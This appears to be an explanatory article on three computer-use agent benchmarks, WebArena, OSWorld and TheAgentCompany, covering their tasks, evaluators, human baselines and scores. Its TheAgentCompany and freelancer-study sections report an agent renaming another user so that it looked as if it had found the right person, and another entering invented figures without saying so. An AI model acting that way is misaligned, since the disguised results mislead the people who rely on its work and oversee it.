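# WebArena, OSWorld and TheAgentCompany: what benchmarks of realistic computer work found about AI agents

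## WebArena and OSWorld, 2023–2024: how the tests work and the first gap between agents and people

WebArena, OSWorld and TheAgentCompany are benchmarks for AI agents that operate computers. Each benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and each task has a rule for deciding whether the agent succeeded. An agent here is a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) connected to tools such as a browser, a terminal or a mouse and keyboard, so that it can take many steps towards a goal instead of writing a single reply. WebArena tests agents on working copies of websites, OSWorld on a complete desktop, and TheAgentCompany in a simulated software firm.

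Many earlier tests ran on simplified websites with few functions. Others used real pages but compared the agent's clicks with a recorded sequence of correct clicks, which penalised an agent for reaching the goal by another route. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built *WebArena* to avoid both problems, using realistic sites and checking what the agent had achieved.

### One task from start to finish

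In one WebArena task, the agent has to plan a tour of Pittsburgh's art museums. It must find the museums on a copy of Wikipedia, locate them on a map, work out an efficient order, and write the route into the README (the front-page description file) of the right repository on a copy of GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code.

The model controls the browser through a harness, software that shows it the page, carries out its actions and limits its steps. At each step the harness sends the model the page's address, the list of open tabs and, in the first experiments, an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the buttons, links and other elements on the page, each with a number. The model writes out some reasoning and then one action, such as clicking element 1582 or typing a line of text into a search box. The harness carries out the action and sends back the new page.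 The run ends when the model issues a stop command or the harness stops it. Zhou and colleagues allowed 30 steps, but ended a run early if the agent repeated one action more than three times on an unchanged page or produced three invalid actions in a row.

A program called the evaluator, sometimes helped by a language model, then decides whether the agent did the task. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls this kind of program a "grader". For the museum tour, the evaluator opens the designated repository and checks the file's contents. The agent passes if the file contains the right route, whatever sequence of clicks put it there.

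WebArena and OSWorld use much the same notation for this loop. The state *s* covers everything on the machine, including databases the agent never sees, and the observation *o* is the part the harness passes to the agent. An action *a* leads to a new state according to a transition function, *T*: *S* × *A* → *S*, and a reward function scores the finished run. WebArena scores each run 0 or 1, but OSWorld can also give a score in between for a partly achieved goal, so its percentages are not strictly shares of tasks completed.

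### WebArena's sites and evaluators

Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University released WebArena in July 2023. They reviewed about 200 examples from their own browser histories and chose to build a shop, a discussion forum, GitLab and the management system of an online store. They built the sites from open-source software and filled them with realistic data, including about 90,000 products in the shop and 127,390 posts in the forum. The agent starts out logged in to an account with an existing history, such as that of a customer with more than 35 orders over two years. Live websites would make a poor test because they change between runs and block bots. WebArena's sites instead run on the researcher's own machine, and a restart returns each one to its starting state.

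WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, sentences with blanks to fill in, so each template yields a little over three tasks on average. Tasks from the same template can differ a good deal in difficulty. Copying one named repository on GitLab takes a few clicks, while copying every repository that belongs to Facebook requires repeating those steps for each one.

When a task calls for an answer, the evaluator compares the agent's answer with a reference. Some answers have to match exactly, while others only have to contain certain strings, such as a customer's name and email address. When an answer could be phrased in many ways, GPT-4 judges whether it means the same as the reference. Zhou and colleagues checked 40 of these verdicts by hand and agreed with 39. When a task changes something on a site, a short program checks the relevant content for the expected result. For example, if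 the task was to ask the New York forum whether one needs a car in the city, the program finds the latest post, confirms that it is in that forum and searches it for the expected phrase. WebArena also includes impossible tasks, such as finding a phone number that the shop does not list, for which the correct response is "N/A".

Rules like these can misjudge answers. For example, a reply that listed every customer in the shop would also pass the string check. Researchers later released a repaired version, WebArena-Verified, with audited tasks and reference answers. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses it in place of the original.

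### OSWorld's desktop

WebArena tests agents only in a web browser. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave them a whole computer: a virtual machine running Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, with Chrome, an email program, a media player, a code editor, an image editor and the LibreOffice suite. The team came from the University of Hong Kong, Salesforce Research, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Waterloo. It included WebArena's first author and released the benchmark in April 2024.

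OSWorld's 369 tasks draw largely on forums, tutorials and how-to videos. Many are worded as a confused user might put them, such as a request from someone who has closed a side panel in the presentation program and cannot get it back. Tasks often begin with work already under way, with files open and windows in odd places. The set includes 101 tasks that span several applications and 30 that are impossible, mostly because the feature does not exist.

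In OSWorld, the agent writes short pieces of Python code that move the mouse to a point on the screen, click, or press keys. This is harder than using WebArena's numbered elements because the model has to work out coordinates. Xie and colleagues tried four ways of showing the model the screen: an accessibility tree, a screenshot, both together, and a screenshot with numbered boxes around the elements.

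The OSWorld team capped each run at 15 steps, which they considered enough for most tasks. Later evidence from *OSWorld-Human* roughly supports them. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) worked out the shortest route a person could take through every task. For single-application tasks, the average ranged from 2.8 actions in the image editor to 13.2 in the spreadsheet, or from 2.0 to 4.5 steps when they grouped actions that need no new look at the screen. The grouped count is probably the fairer comparison, since one OSWorld step can hold several lines of code. An agent that took the shortest route therefore had steps to spare, but one that misclicked and had to recover could easily run out.

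Checking the results took more work than in WebArena because every application stores its data differently. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 evaluation functions. For a task that asks the agent to delete Amazon's tracking data, the evaluator reads the browser's cookies afterwards. For a spreadsheet task, it may compare the saved file with a reference copy. Nine computer science students, all co-authors, spent about 1,800 hours on the tasks. Before a task was added, two students who had not written it tried it.

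### The first scores

GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, completed 14.41% of WebArena's tasks when Zhou and colleagues had it reason in writing before each action, while people completed 78.24%. GPT-3.5 completed 8.75% at best, and Google's text-bison-001 completed 5.05%.

GPT-4's score of 14.41% and the human score of 78.24% are not quite comparable, because the guidelines told people to answer "N/A" if a task was impossible, while GPT-4's prompt had no such hint. With the hint, GPT-4 scored only 11.70%, because it gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Deleting the hint raised its score by almost a quarter, but the share of impossible tasks it recognised fell from 77.78% to 44.44%. A difference of a few points between two agents may therefore come from the wording of their prompts.

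On OSWorld, people completed 72.36% of the tasks, while the best agent completed 12.24%. That agent was GPT-4, working from the accessibility tree without seeing the screen. No model working from screenshots alone scored above 5.80%.

| OSWorld tasks | Number | Best agent overall (GPT-4) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 24 | 20.83% | 75.00% |
| Office programs | 117 | 3.58% | 71.79% |
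| Browser, email, media player | 78 | 25.64% | 70.51% |
| Code and image editors | 49 | 26.53% | 73.47% |
| Several applications | 101 | 2.97% | 73.27% |
| All | 369 | 12.24% | 72.36% |

People had no particular difficulty with tasks that involved several applications, but agents failed almost all of them. Xie and colleagues reported a best agent score of 6.57% on these tasks, from a version of GPT-4 that reads images, although their results table lists 7.56% for the newer GPT-4o.

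These scores are now out of date. According to *cua-speedrun* (2026), developers of several newer models have reported above-human results on OSWorld-Verified, the revision with repaired tasks that the *OSWorld* project announced in July 2025.

### Why the first agents failed

On the desktop, the most common fault was clicking in the wrong place, which Xie and colleagues found in more than three quarters of the 550 failed runs they examined. The agent often wrote a sound plan but gave the wrong coordinates. After a wrong click, it sometimes clicked again in the same place, or opened a window it did not need and could not get back. In one run, an agent searching for Nike jerseys hit the favourites button by mistake and never returned to the search. Pop-ups and cookie notices caused similar trouble.

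Rearranging or cluttering the screen made agents perform much worse, even on tasks they had done well on. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which an agent succeeded about half the time and moved the windows, shrank them, or covered the screen with irrelevant programs. Performance dropped by more than 60%, and in some conditions by about 80%.

Zhou and colleagues point to weak exploration and poor recovery from errors as reasons WebArena's agents failed. When asked for the best-selling product of 2022, GPT-4 used the list of recent best-sellers on the store's home page instead of generating the sales report that held the answer. In another run, it repeatedly typed the same search term into a box that already contained it until it ran out of steps. Inaccurate clicking cannot explain the agents' failures, because they selected page elements by number. GPT-4 was also inconsistent across similar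 tasks. In one comparison of 61 task templates, it completed every task in only four.

Agents found some tasks easy that people find hard, and vice versa. They tended to do well at tasks they could complete with a typed command, such as extracting the subtitles from a video file or force-closing a frozen program, but failed at centring a heading in a document. They sometimes ignored instructions in favour of a command, as when an agent was told to cut a video clip with the image editor GIMP and used a command-line tool instead.

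### Who the people were

The human baselines for WebArena and OSWorld, meaning the success rates of people asked to do the tasks, came from small exercises with students. These baselines later became the scores that agents had to beat.

For WebArena, five computer science graduate students attempted 170 tasks, each from a different template, and took an average of 110 seconds per task. They completed 133 tasks, or 78.24%. In about half of the 37 failures, the student had misread the request or left it unfinished, for example by giving a travel distance instead of a travel time, or a name without the required email address. In the rest, the student went completely off target. With only 170 tasks, the success rate has a sampling uncertainty of about six percentage points either way.

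OSWorld's participants were computer science students with basic computer skills who had not seen the tasks or used the software before. Xie and colleagues do not state how many there were. They covered all 369 tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, though a fair number of tasks took 900 seconds or more. Their success rate fell from 84.91% on tasks that took under a minute to 49.57% on those that took over three minutes. Some of that drop is to be expected, since people who are lost also take longer. Xie and colleagues describe human performance as steady across types of task, which is true of the broad groups in the table, but it varies much more between individual programs, from 80.85% in the presentation software to 46.67% (7 of 15 tasks) in the email client. Unfamiliar menus probably account for a good part of the failures, and Xie and colleagues also mention careless slips in repetitive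 work such as copying and pasting.

In a further test by Xie and colleagues, people scored 88% on 100 of WebArena's tasks under the same conditions as the OSWorld tasks. The original WebArena paper reported a score ten points lower, from different students and a different sample of tasks, so either figure could have become the benchmark's "human level".

Neither baseline is an upper limit on human performance. Abhyankar and colleagues had two graduate students work out a solution to every OSWorld task, using the forum posts and reference files behind the tasks, and then perform it in the virtual machine. All 369 solutions passed the evaluator. The students had the answers and could check each other's work, so their 100% doesn't measure ordinary performance, but it does show that people can complete the 28% of tasks failed in the OSWorld baseline.

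The human figures also don't measure how well a skilled worker would do. A computer science student has to look for sales reports that someone who runs an online store would know where to find. On GitLab, the students may have had an advantage. Zhou and colleagues concede that an average user may not know what a merge request (a proposed change to shared code) is, and that other participants might have scored differently.

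These human baselines were still fairly careful by the standards of the field. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, counted 146 papers with a human baseline and 305 without one, and TheAgentCompany would also lack one. The human figure in *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), a similar test on Windows, came from one casual user over about an hour and a half. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) sets a much higher standard. It calls for a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school and who work with the same instructions and tools as the AI. Nobody has measured the WebArena or OSWorld tasks that way. An agent that scores 73% on OSWorld does about as well as students using the programs for the first time, but nobody knows how well an experienced office worker would do.

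## TheAgentCompany, 2024–2025: agents in a simulated software firm

WebArena's researchers drew on their own browser histories to choose its tasks. In *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) object that this favours what computer science academics do and ignores how important a task is or how long it takes. Their benchmark instead gives agents the work of a small software company. Most of the team came from Carnegie Mellon University, and four members had also worked on WebArena, including Graham Neubig, who directed the new project. They released the benchmark in December 2024 and added newer models in May 2025.

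### The firm and its staff

The imaginary company sells databases and AI software. Its intranet consists of four open-source applications: GitLab for code, ownCloud for shared files and office documents, Plane for project management and RocketChat for messages. Researchers host these themselves and can reset them, as with WebArena's sites. The agent's equivalent of a work laptop is a sealed-off Linux system with a browser, a code editor and a terminal.

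A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plays the agent's colleagues. Each colleague has a profile with a name, job and responsibilities, and the agent reaches them through RocketChat. Some tasks require the agent to ask them for something. In one, the agent has to schedule a meeting between two employees, one free on Wednesday and Thursday and the other only on Thursday. In another, it has to persuade a colleague to cut back an equipment request that exceeds the department's budget.

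Each run gives one agent one task. The colleagues, like the websites, are part of the test environment, and nobody scores their work.

### Where the tasks came from

Xu and colleagues started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. They looked for occupations with many workers, then estimated the value of the work by multiplying the number of workers by the median salary. General managers, software developers, financial managers and registered nurses ranked high. They excluded nursing because it requires physical work, and chose a software company because it employs people in several of the other occupations.

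The labour data had less influence on the individual tasks, which the team based on O\*NET's task lists, their own experience of such jobs and lists they brainstormed with language models. Twenty students, software engineers and project managers spent about 3,000 hours on the work, and some tasks took more than ten hours to build and check. Ten working software engineers helped write the programming tasks, and two senior HR and administrative staff helped with the HR, administration and finance tasks. The team mostly chose tasks with clear goals.

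TheAgentCompany has 175 tasks. In one finance task, the agent has to fill in part of a US tax form using the company's accounts and a file of wages, and ask the finance director about two ambiguous questions. In one programming task, it has to download a database program, build it and run it as a server.

### How the scoring works

WebArena and OSWorld check mainly how things stand at the end of a run. Xu and colleagues also split each task into checkpoints, intermediate results that earn points of their own. They report full completion, the share of tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint, and a partial score:

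partial score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 if everything is complete

The formula gives much more credit for finishing a task than for nearly finishing it. An agent that earns 3 of 4 points scores 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, and earning the fourth point would raise its score to 1.

One of the longer tasks is to close a two-week "sprint" on a programming project. The agent must move unfinished items to the next sprint, message the people responsible, run a script that measures how much of the code the tests cover, upload a report and revise it after a manager's comments. In Xu and colleagues' example, the agent moves the items and sends the messages. It then downloads the code but fails to run the script, and gets no further. The agent earns 4 of 8 points and a partial score of 0.25.

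Most evaluators are short Python programs that inspect files, websites or chat messages. In 51 tasks a language model helps to judge the work, usually after a simple keyword search is inconclusive. The judge and the simulated colleagues both run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also the top-scoring agent model in the first round. Xu et al. don't test whether sharing a model with them raised its score. Gemini 2.5 Pro later scored higher with the same judge and colleagues.

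### The scores

In December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 24.0% of the tasks. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came second with 11.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 8.6%. In the May 2025 update, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3% and scored 39.3% with partial credit included. It averaged about 27 steps (calls to the model) and $4.20 per task, compared with 29 steps and $6.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The rise from 24.0% to 30.3% amounts to 11 more tasks, 53 compared with 42. Some of that increase may be due to the harness. Xu and colleagues ran almost every model in OpenHands, an open-source harness that lets a model browse and run commands and Python code, but they used a newer version for the newer models. The choice of harness can affect scores considerably on this benchmark. In OWL RolePlay, which divides the work among several agents, GPT-4o and a second OpenAI model together completed 4.0% of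 tasks, less than half of GPT-4o's score in OpenHands. The main agent handed browsing to a helper that often ran out of steps, and the next attempt often failed to continue from where the last had stopped.

On the tasks it failed, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned roughly a quarter of the available points, so its typical failure was well short of completion. This estimate comes from its two published figures. A partial score of 39.3% with full completion of 30.3% means that it earned about 48% of the available points on an average task, including the tasks it completed.

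| Type of task | Number | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 69 | 30.4% | 37.7% |
| Project management | 28 | 35.7% | 39.3% |
| Human resources | 29 | 24.1% | 34.5% |
| Data science | 14 | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Administration | 15 | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| Finance | 12 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Other | 8 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| All | 175 | 24.0% | 30.3% |

Agents did much better at programming than at administration and finance, although most people would find collecting figures for a spreadsheet easier than building a database server. Xu and colleagues suggest that AI companies have concentrated on coding because prominent benchmarks measure it and because there is a lot of public code to train on. Companies keep their administrative and financial records private, so models have few examples of that work to train on.

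The paper offers this as a hypothesis, and the results only partly fit it. Agents also did well at project management and, in Gemini's case, human resources, though little of that work is public either. The software a task required may matter as much as its subject. Gemini completed 41.2% of the tasks that used Plane and 33.8% of those that used GitLab, but only 12.9% of those that used ownCloud, which has complicated online office programs. Administrative and financial tasks often involve spreadsheets and scanned documents, so they probably suffered most. The groups are also small, and a score of 8.3% in finance means the agent completed one task out of twelve.

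### Three failures

Xu and colleagues describe three mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. They don't count how often each occurred.

In the first, the agent had to ask a colleague named Alex who to introduce itself to next. Alex recommended Chen Xinyi, but the agent treated the task as finished without contacting her. (The model playing Alex had also apparently made up Chen's job, since it placed her on the frontend team and the company's staff list has her as the HR manager.) Xu and colleagues attribute the agent's failure to a lack of social skills and cite low scores on tasks that involve RocketChat. The weaker models did score low on those tasks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 29.1% of them, close to its overall average.

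The second failure involved a welcome pop-up in ownCloud. Agents in OpenHands, which read the page as text, got stuck because they couldn't click the "x" to close the pop-up. OWL RolePlay, which works from images of the page, had less trouble with it but clicked on the wrong elements more often. Part of the problem therefore comes from how the harness presents the page.

In the third case, the agent could not find the person it was supposed to question on RocketChat, so it changed another user's name to that person's and carried on. Xu and colleagues call this "deceiving oneself", but in a real company it would deceive other people too. Unlike the first two agents, which only left work undone, this one altered the company's records to make it look as if it had found the right person.

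### No human comparison

Xu and colleagues did not measure human success rates on these tasks, so TheAgentCompany provides no measured gap between agents and humans. A task can take a person from ten minutes to several hours, and the team could not afford to recruit enough people with the right backgrounds. People did complete every task during development, which confirms that the tasks are possible.

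The 30% score is hard to interpret because it depends on the mix of tasks. Neubig said the team mixed easy and hard tasks and tried to create them "so no one could do them all", according to Warehouse Automation's *Worst Employees You'll Never Hire*, a repost of Carnegie Mellon's own news story. With a different mix, the same agent could have scored 15% or 60%.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), a later study by Wang, Shao and colleagues, compared four agents, including ChatGPT Agent and OpenHands running Claude Sonnet 4, with 48 freelancers who had relevant experience. Three freelancers did each of the 16 tasks, some of which came from TheAgentCompany, while others were new tasks in areas such as writing and design. The freelancers could use any software, and about a quarter of their recorded work involved AI tools. The agents' success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower than the humans',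 but they took 88.3% less time on tasks that both completed. The agents also did things that resemble the renaming of the user. For example, one could not read the figures in photographed bills, so it entered invented but plausible numbers in a spreadsheet without saying so. The study gives good reason to think that skilled people would beat the 2025 agents on TheAgentCompany, but it can't supply a human baseline for all 175 of the benchmark's tasks because it included only a few of them.

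### From tasks to jobs

Xu and colleagues warn readers not to conclude from the results that a particular job is in danger of full automation, because the benchmark does not cover everything that people in any one occupation do. At most, the results bear on whether agents could speed up or take over certain tasks within a job. The tasks are also simpler than much real work, because a program has to be able to check them. None requires the agent to think of a new product or design a large system. The team wrote most of the tasks from their own knowledge of software companies, so the tasks may differ from what those companies need done.

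In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, again including Neubig, measured how much of the US labour market such benchmarks cover. They sampled about 10,000 of the 72,342 tasks in 43 benchmarks and had GPT-5 match each one to the occupations and skills in O\*NET. Human reviewers agreed with the model about 90% of the time on a sample of 90 tasks.

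They found that most benchmark tasks were in computing and mathematics, a field that employs 7.6% of American workers. Management accounted for 1.4% of the tasks, even though they estimate that 88% of managers' work is digital, and legal work accounted for 0.3%. They think this is because benchmark designers prefer work that they can describe in a sentence and check automatically. Many tasks involved getting information or working with computers, but very few involved dealing with other people, which almost every job requires.

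In this comparison, TheAgentCompany covers a larger share of skills than of fields of work. Its tasks involve 56.1% of the skills, second only to 58.5% for GDPval, a benchmark of professional assignments. But they cover only 7 of the 23 broad occupational fields, or 30.4%. OSWorld covers the same share and WebArena 39.1%, so starting from labour data did not give TheAgentCompany a wider spread of occupations. Setting every task in one software company probably limited its range. These percentages are also generous, because a field counts as covered if even one task matches it.

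### "Total disaster"

The benchmark reached a wide audience in spring 2025. Business Insider reported on it first, according to Tech.co's *A Fake Company Staffed Only With AI Agents Was a Total Disaster*. Newser's *Fake Firm Staffed With Bots Was a 'Total Disaster'* credits Business Insider with the phrase "total disaster", which both headlines use. Futurism called the results "laughably chaotic" and told readers that AI would not take their jobs anytime soon "because it literally can't".

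Xu and colleagues gave one agent at a time a task and counted how many it finished. They did not staff a company with agents and watch it fail, as these articles describe. Tech.co also misread the costs. Each task took about 30 steps and cost $6 in total, but Tech.co warned that each job involved about 30 tasks at $6 apiece.

After the May update, news coverage emphasized the failure rate. Joe Wilkins's Futurism article *The Percentage of Tasks AI Agents Are Currently Failing At* reported that the best agent failed at office tasks 70% of the time. Wilkins also cited a forecast by the consulting firm Gartner that businesses would cancel over 40% of their AI agent projects by 2027, and concluded that agents were probably "just the latest bit of empty tech industry promises". The Stack, a trade publication, also presented the study alongside Gartner's warning.

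The 70% figure is accurate as the share of tasks left unfinished. But Wilkins wrongly treats the partial score as a second success rate and subtracts it from 100 to get a failure rate of 61.7% (the published score would give 60.7%). An agent that earned half the points on every task but finished none would have a partial score of 25%, and it would be misleading to say it failed at three quarters of its work. The larger problem is drawing conclusions about careers from these task results, which can't show whether a job is in danger or safe.

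Xu and colleagues wrote of a "nuanced picture", in which agents could do a good share of the simpler tasks alone but not the longer and harder ones. Neubig said the 24% in the first results "was similar to or slightly above my expectations", which he based partly on his experience with WebArena. Still, the researchers' side contributed to the coverage. In its news story, the university joked about "incompetent employees" and said the results should comfort people worried about AI replacing them. Xu and colleagues also concluded that a "big gap" separates agents from doing most human jobs, a stronger claim than their own warning about jobs allows.

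Early scores were still cited after newer models had surpassed them. In January 2026, TechCentral.ie (2026) presented Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result as evidence of what "current AI" could do, eight months after Gemini 2.5 Pro had surpassed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 30.3% is the highest score in the paper's September 2025 version, but the model dates from that spring, so its score doesn't show how well the much stronger agents of late 2026 would do on the same tasks.

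## How agents reached the human figures on WebArena and OSWorld, and what the scores measure

Unlike TheAgentCompany, WebArena and OSWorld have human scores to compare agents with. AI companies quoted scores on both benchmarks when they began launching agents that operate computers.

### OSWorld: from 14.9% to above the human score

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could look at a screen, move the cursor and type. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reported that it scored 14.9% on OSWorld from screenshots alone, nearly twice the next-best system's 7.8%, and 22.0% when allowed more steps. A companion article, *Developing a computer use model*, put people at 70–75% and described the model as "nowhere near human-level skill". During recorded demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped one screen recording, losing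 the footage, and in another it left a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone. Anthropic warned that the feature was experimental and advised developers to start with low-risk tasks.

OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on websites. *Computer-Using Agent* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that Operator's model scored 38.1% on OSWorld and 58.1% on WebArena, compared with 72.4% and 78.2% for humans. OpenAI warned that the model would not be reliable in every situation, and published results from some trials of everyday requests. The model made a shopping list in a to-do app in all 10 attempts, but completed a search for a Seattle townhouse in 3 of 10. It succeeded in 8 of 10 searches for a London concert hall when the prompt gave exact hours and mentioned the site's filters, and in 3 of 10 without those details.

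OpenAI published an OSWorld run in which the model was prompted to act without asking for permission. Operator asks its user to confirm before it sends an email or places an order, so the model had less supervision in the benchmark than it had with customers.

| Date | Agent | Version of OSWorld | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | Original | 12.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original | 14.9% |
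| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | Original | 38.1% |
| July 2025 | CoACT-1 | OSWorld-Verified | 60.8% |
| February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OSWorld-Verified | 72.5% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | OSWorld-Verified | 75.0% |

Agents reached the human score of 72.36% on OSWorld around the start of 2026. Aigazine reported 72.6% in December 2025 for a system that combined GPT-5 with Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed with 72.5%, less than one task above the human score. TechFinitive's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets much better at office jobs* presented this as a rise from 14.9% at the 2024 launch, but Anthropic noted under its chart that the scores before Sonnet 4.5 came from the original OSWorld and the later ones from the repaired version.

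OpenAI made the most direct comparison with people. When it launched GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026 (The Next Web, 2026), it described the model's score of 75.0% as "surpassing human performance at 72.4%". In the same announcement, it revised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, from 64.7% to 74.0%. The only change it reported was a new setting that kept images at their original resolution. That setting therefore moved GPT-5.3-Codex from well below the human score to above it, and GPT-5.4 scored only one point higher.

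Scores kept rising during 2026. The website gentic.news, which compiles results from leaderboards and developers' own publications, lists 78.7% for an OpenAI model, 79.6% for an Anthropic research preview from April and 82.8% for another Anthropic model. The 82.8% also followed changes to the harness, which fixed the tool for zooming in on the screen and greatly raised the limit on how much the model could write per turn.

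### WebArena: four tasks above the human score

WebArena scores rose more slowly after Operator. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists 74.3%, from February 2026, as the highest score. In May 2026, Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues at the Japanese company NEC reported in *cotomi Act* that a browser agent had completed 80.4% of the tasks that people had attempted, above the human score of 78.2%. The agent completed 75.7% of all 812 tasks.

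Much of their work went into the harness. By default, it sends the model only the visible part of the page, and the model can ask for the rest. It replaces pages from earlier steps with short descriptions of what changed, such as a new button appearing. The model can also scroll straight to an element instead of moving down the page gradually. With these features, the agent reached 76.5% on the tasks people had done, still below the human score. It gained the last 3.9 points by weighing several candidate actions before each step and splitting some tasks among helper agents.

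Oyamada and colleagues raised the success rate of the open model Gemma 4 31B on 82 WebArena-Verified tasks from 40.6% to 53.3% just by adding descriptions of what had changed on the page.

The agent's lead over people is small: it completed 144 of 179 tasks, and the human score of 78.2% would be equivalent to 140. Sampling uncertainty is about six percentage points either way, so a gap of four tasks could easily be chance. The two sets of tasks also may not match exactly, since Zhou and colleagues reported their human score for 170 tasks.

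People attempted only some of the benchmark's tasks, so the agent's lower score on the full benchmark doesn't show that it is worse than people. The tasks people attempted seem to be easier. Another agent, OpAgent, scored 74.9% on them and 71.6% overall, and two other agents in the comparison also scored higher on them than overall. People might also have scored lower on the full benchmark.

Scoring differed between teams too. Oyamada and colleagues found that WebArena's evaluator passed or failed a fair number of attempts wrongly, so they had three annotators check every verdict by hand. They relied on published results for competing agents. *Surfer 2* (2025) used the majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges, with its own prompts for each category of site. Two WebArena scores a few points apart may therefore reflect different scoring rules.

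### A human score from before the repairs

The comparison on OSWorld has a different problem, because the benchmark changed after people took it. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), from XLANG Lab, the group behind OSWorld, describes how about ten people spent roughly two months fixing more than 300 reported problems. Websites had changed their layout or begun to block bots. Some instructions had several reasonable readings, and some evaluators rejected valid work. One task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and the repaired evaluator accepts the result whether or not the blank line between them is also double-spaced. The team had marked another task, changing the code editor's background, as impossible, but models found an extension that could do it.

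XLANG Lab said it had mostly changed the evaluators and kept the original instructions where it could, so that scores would stay comparable. A later review by the research group Epoch AI found that the July 2025 update had changed most of the instructions, and that XLANG Lab had since changed about another 10%. Some of the rise in scores since 2024 may therefore come from easier or clearer tasks.

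Nobody appears to have published a retest of people on the repaired tasks. XLANG Lab compared agents with the "~72% from our original study", and OpenAI used the same number for GPT-5.4. The original human score of 72.4% is probably too low a bar for OSWorld-Verified, since a faulty evaluator could fail a student as easily as an agent. Nobody knows how much better people would do on the repaired version, but the difference could be large, like the ten-point gap between the two human scores on WebArena.

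### What an OSWorld score measures

Epoch AI's review of OSWorld covers 361 tasks, leaving out eight that need Google Drive. One author inspected and classified every task, and a second checked a random sample. They concluded that a near-perfect score would mean a model can do simple, realistic tasks in common open-source programs on Linux. Most tasks take fewer than ten actions and would take a person a few minutes. Only about 12% need more than 20 actions. One, marking multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet, takes 104 actions.

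Many tasks also require little use of the graphical interface, the windows, buttons and menus a person would click. About 15% of tasks, such as installing an extension for the code editor, need only a terminal. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands or Python code. For example, an agent can fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it by writing a short script that edits the file, instead of working in the spreadsheet program. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install software packages for this kind of work even though its harness had no separate tool for running code.

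OSWorld allows this, and a user who wants a finished spreadsheet may not care how the agent produced it. But it matters if the benchmark is meant to test, as OpenAI describes it, navigating a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. An agent that completed all of the 45% of tasks that need little clicking could score 75% overall by completing only about 55% of the rest, which depend heavily on the graphical interface. Real agents' results probably don't divide so neatly, but the overall score can't rule it out.

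Interpreting the instructions was often the hardest part. In one task, the agent has to "align" text boxes on three slides, which could mean moving the boxes or aligning the text inside them. Epoch AI's two authors disagreed about whether the instruction was too ambiguous to follow. An agent that guesses wrong fails the task even if it uses the program perfectly.

Epoch AI judged that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors, even after the repairs. In one, the reference answer for a median price is 24.93, but the reviewers calculated 25.27. In another, the user asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the evaluator also requires pickup and return at noon, which the user never mentioned. About 10% of tasks depend on live websites, so changes to those sites can make the tasks harder or impossible.

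An OSWorld score doesn't measure speed either, because a success counts the same whether it takes two minutes or forty. In June 2025, Abhyankar and colleagues found that agents could take tens of minutes over a task that an expert could finish in a couple of minutes. Agents have become faster since then.

### Successes that the evaluators missed

El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues audited all 812 WebArena tasks for *WebArena Verified*. They clarified ambiguous instructions, corrected evaluators that didn't match the task, and replaced string matching with comparisons that treat "Jan" and "January" as the same month. When a task changes something on a site, the new evaluator checks the site's underlying data. The agent must also state what kind of operation it performed and whether it succeeded, using specific error codes instead of a catch-all "N/A". On the one agent they tested, these changes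 reduced wrongly recorded failures by about 11%.

GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% on WebArena-Verified. OpenAI did not report a human score with this result, and the 2023 human score of 78.2% would not be a fair comparison because the tasks and scoring rules have changed.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such errors occur. In July 2026 the team took 150 public runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, including 57 from OSWorld-Verified and 23 from WebArena. The WebArena runs came from a collection released with *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) to test automatic evaluators. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model separately reviewed the reasoning, actions and screenshots in every run. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 runs, including all 74 on which the models disagreed.

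They concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 runs (10.7%), the agent had done the task but the evaluator marked it as a failure. In one WebArena run, for example, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum and was still failed. In the other seven runs (4.7%), the task was broken. One OSWorld task, for example, asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. Another five runs were unclear, and in the remaining 122 the agent had failed.

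For an agent that scores 70%, the evaluator errors would hide about three points:

hidden successes = (100% − 70%) × 10.7% ≈ 3.2 points

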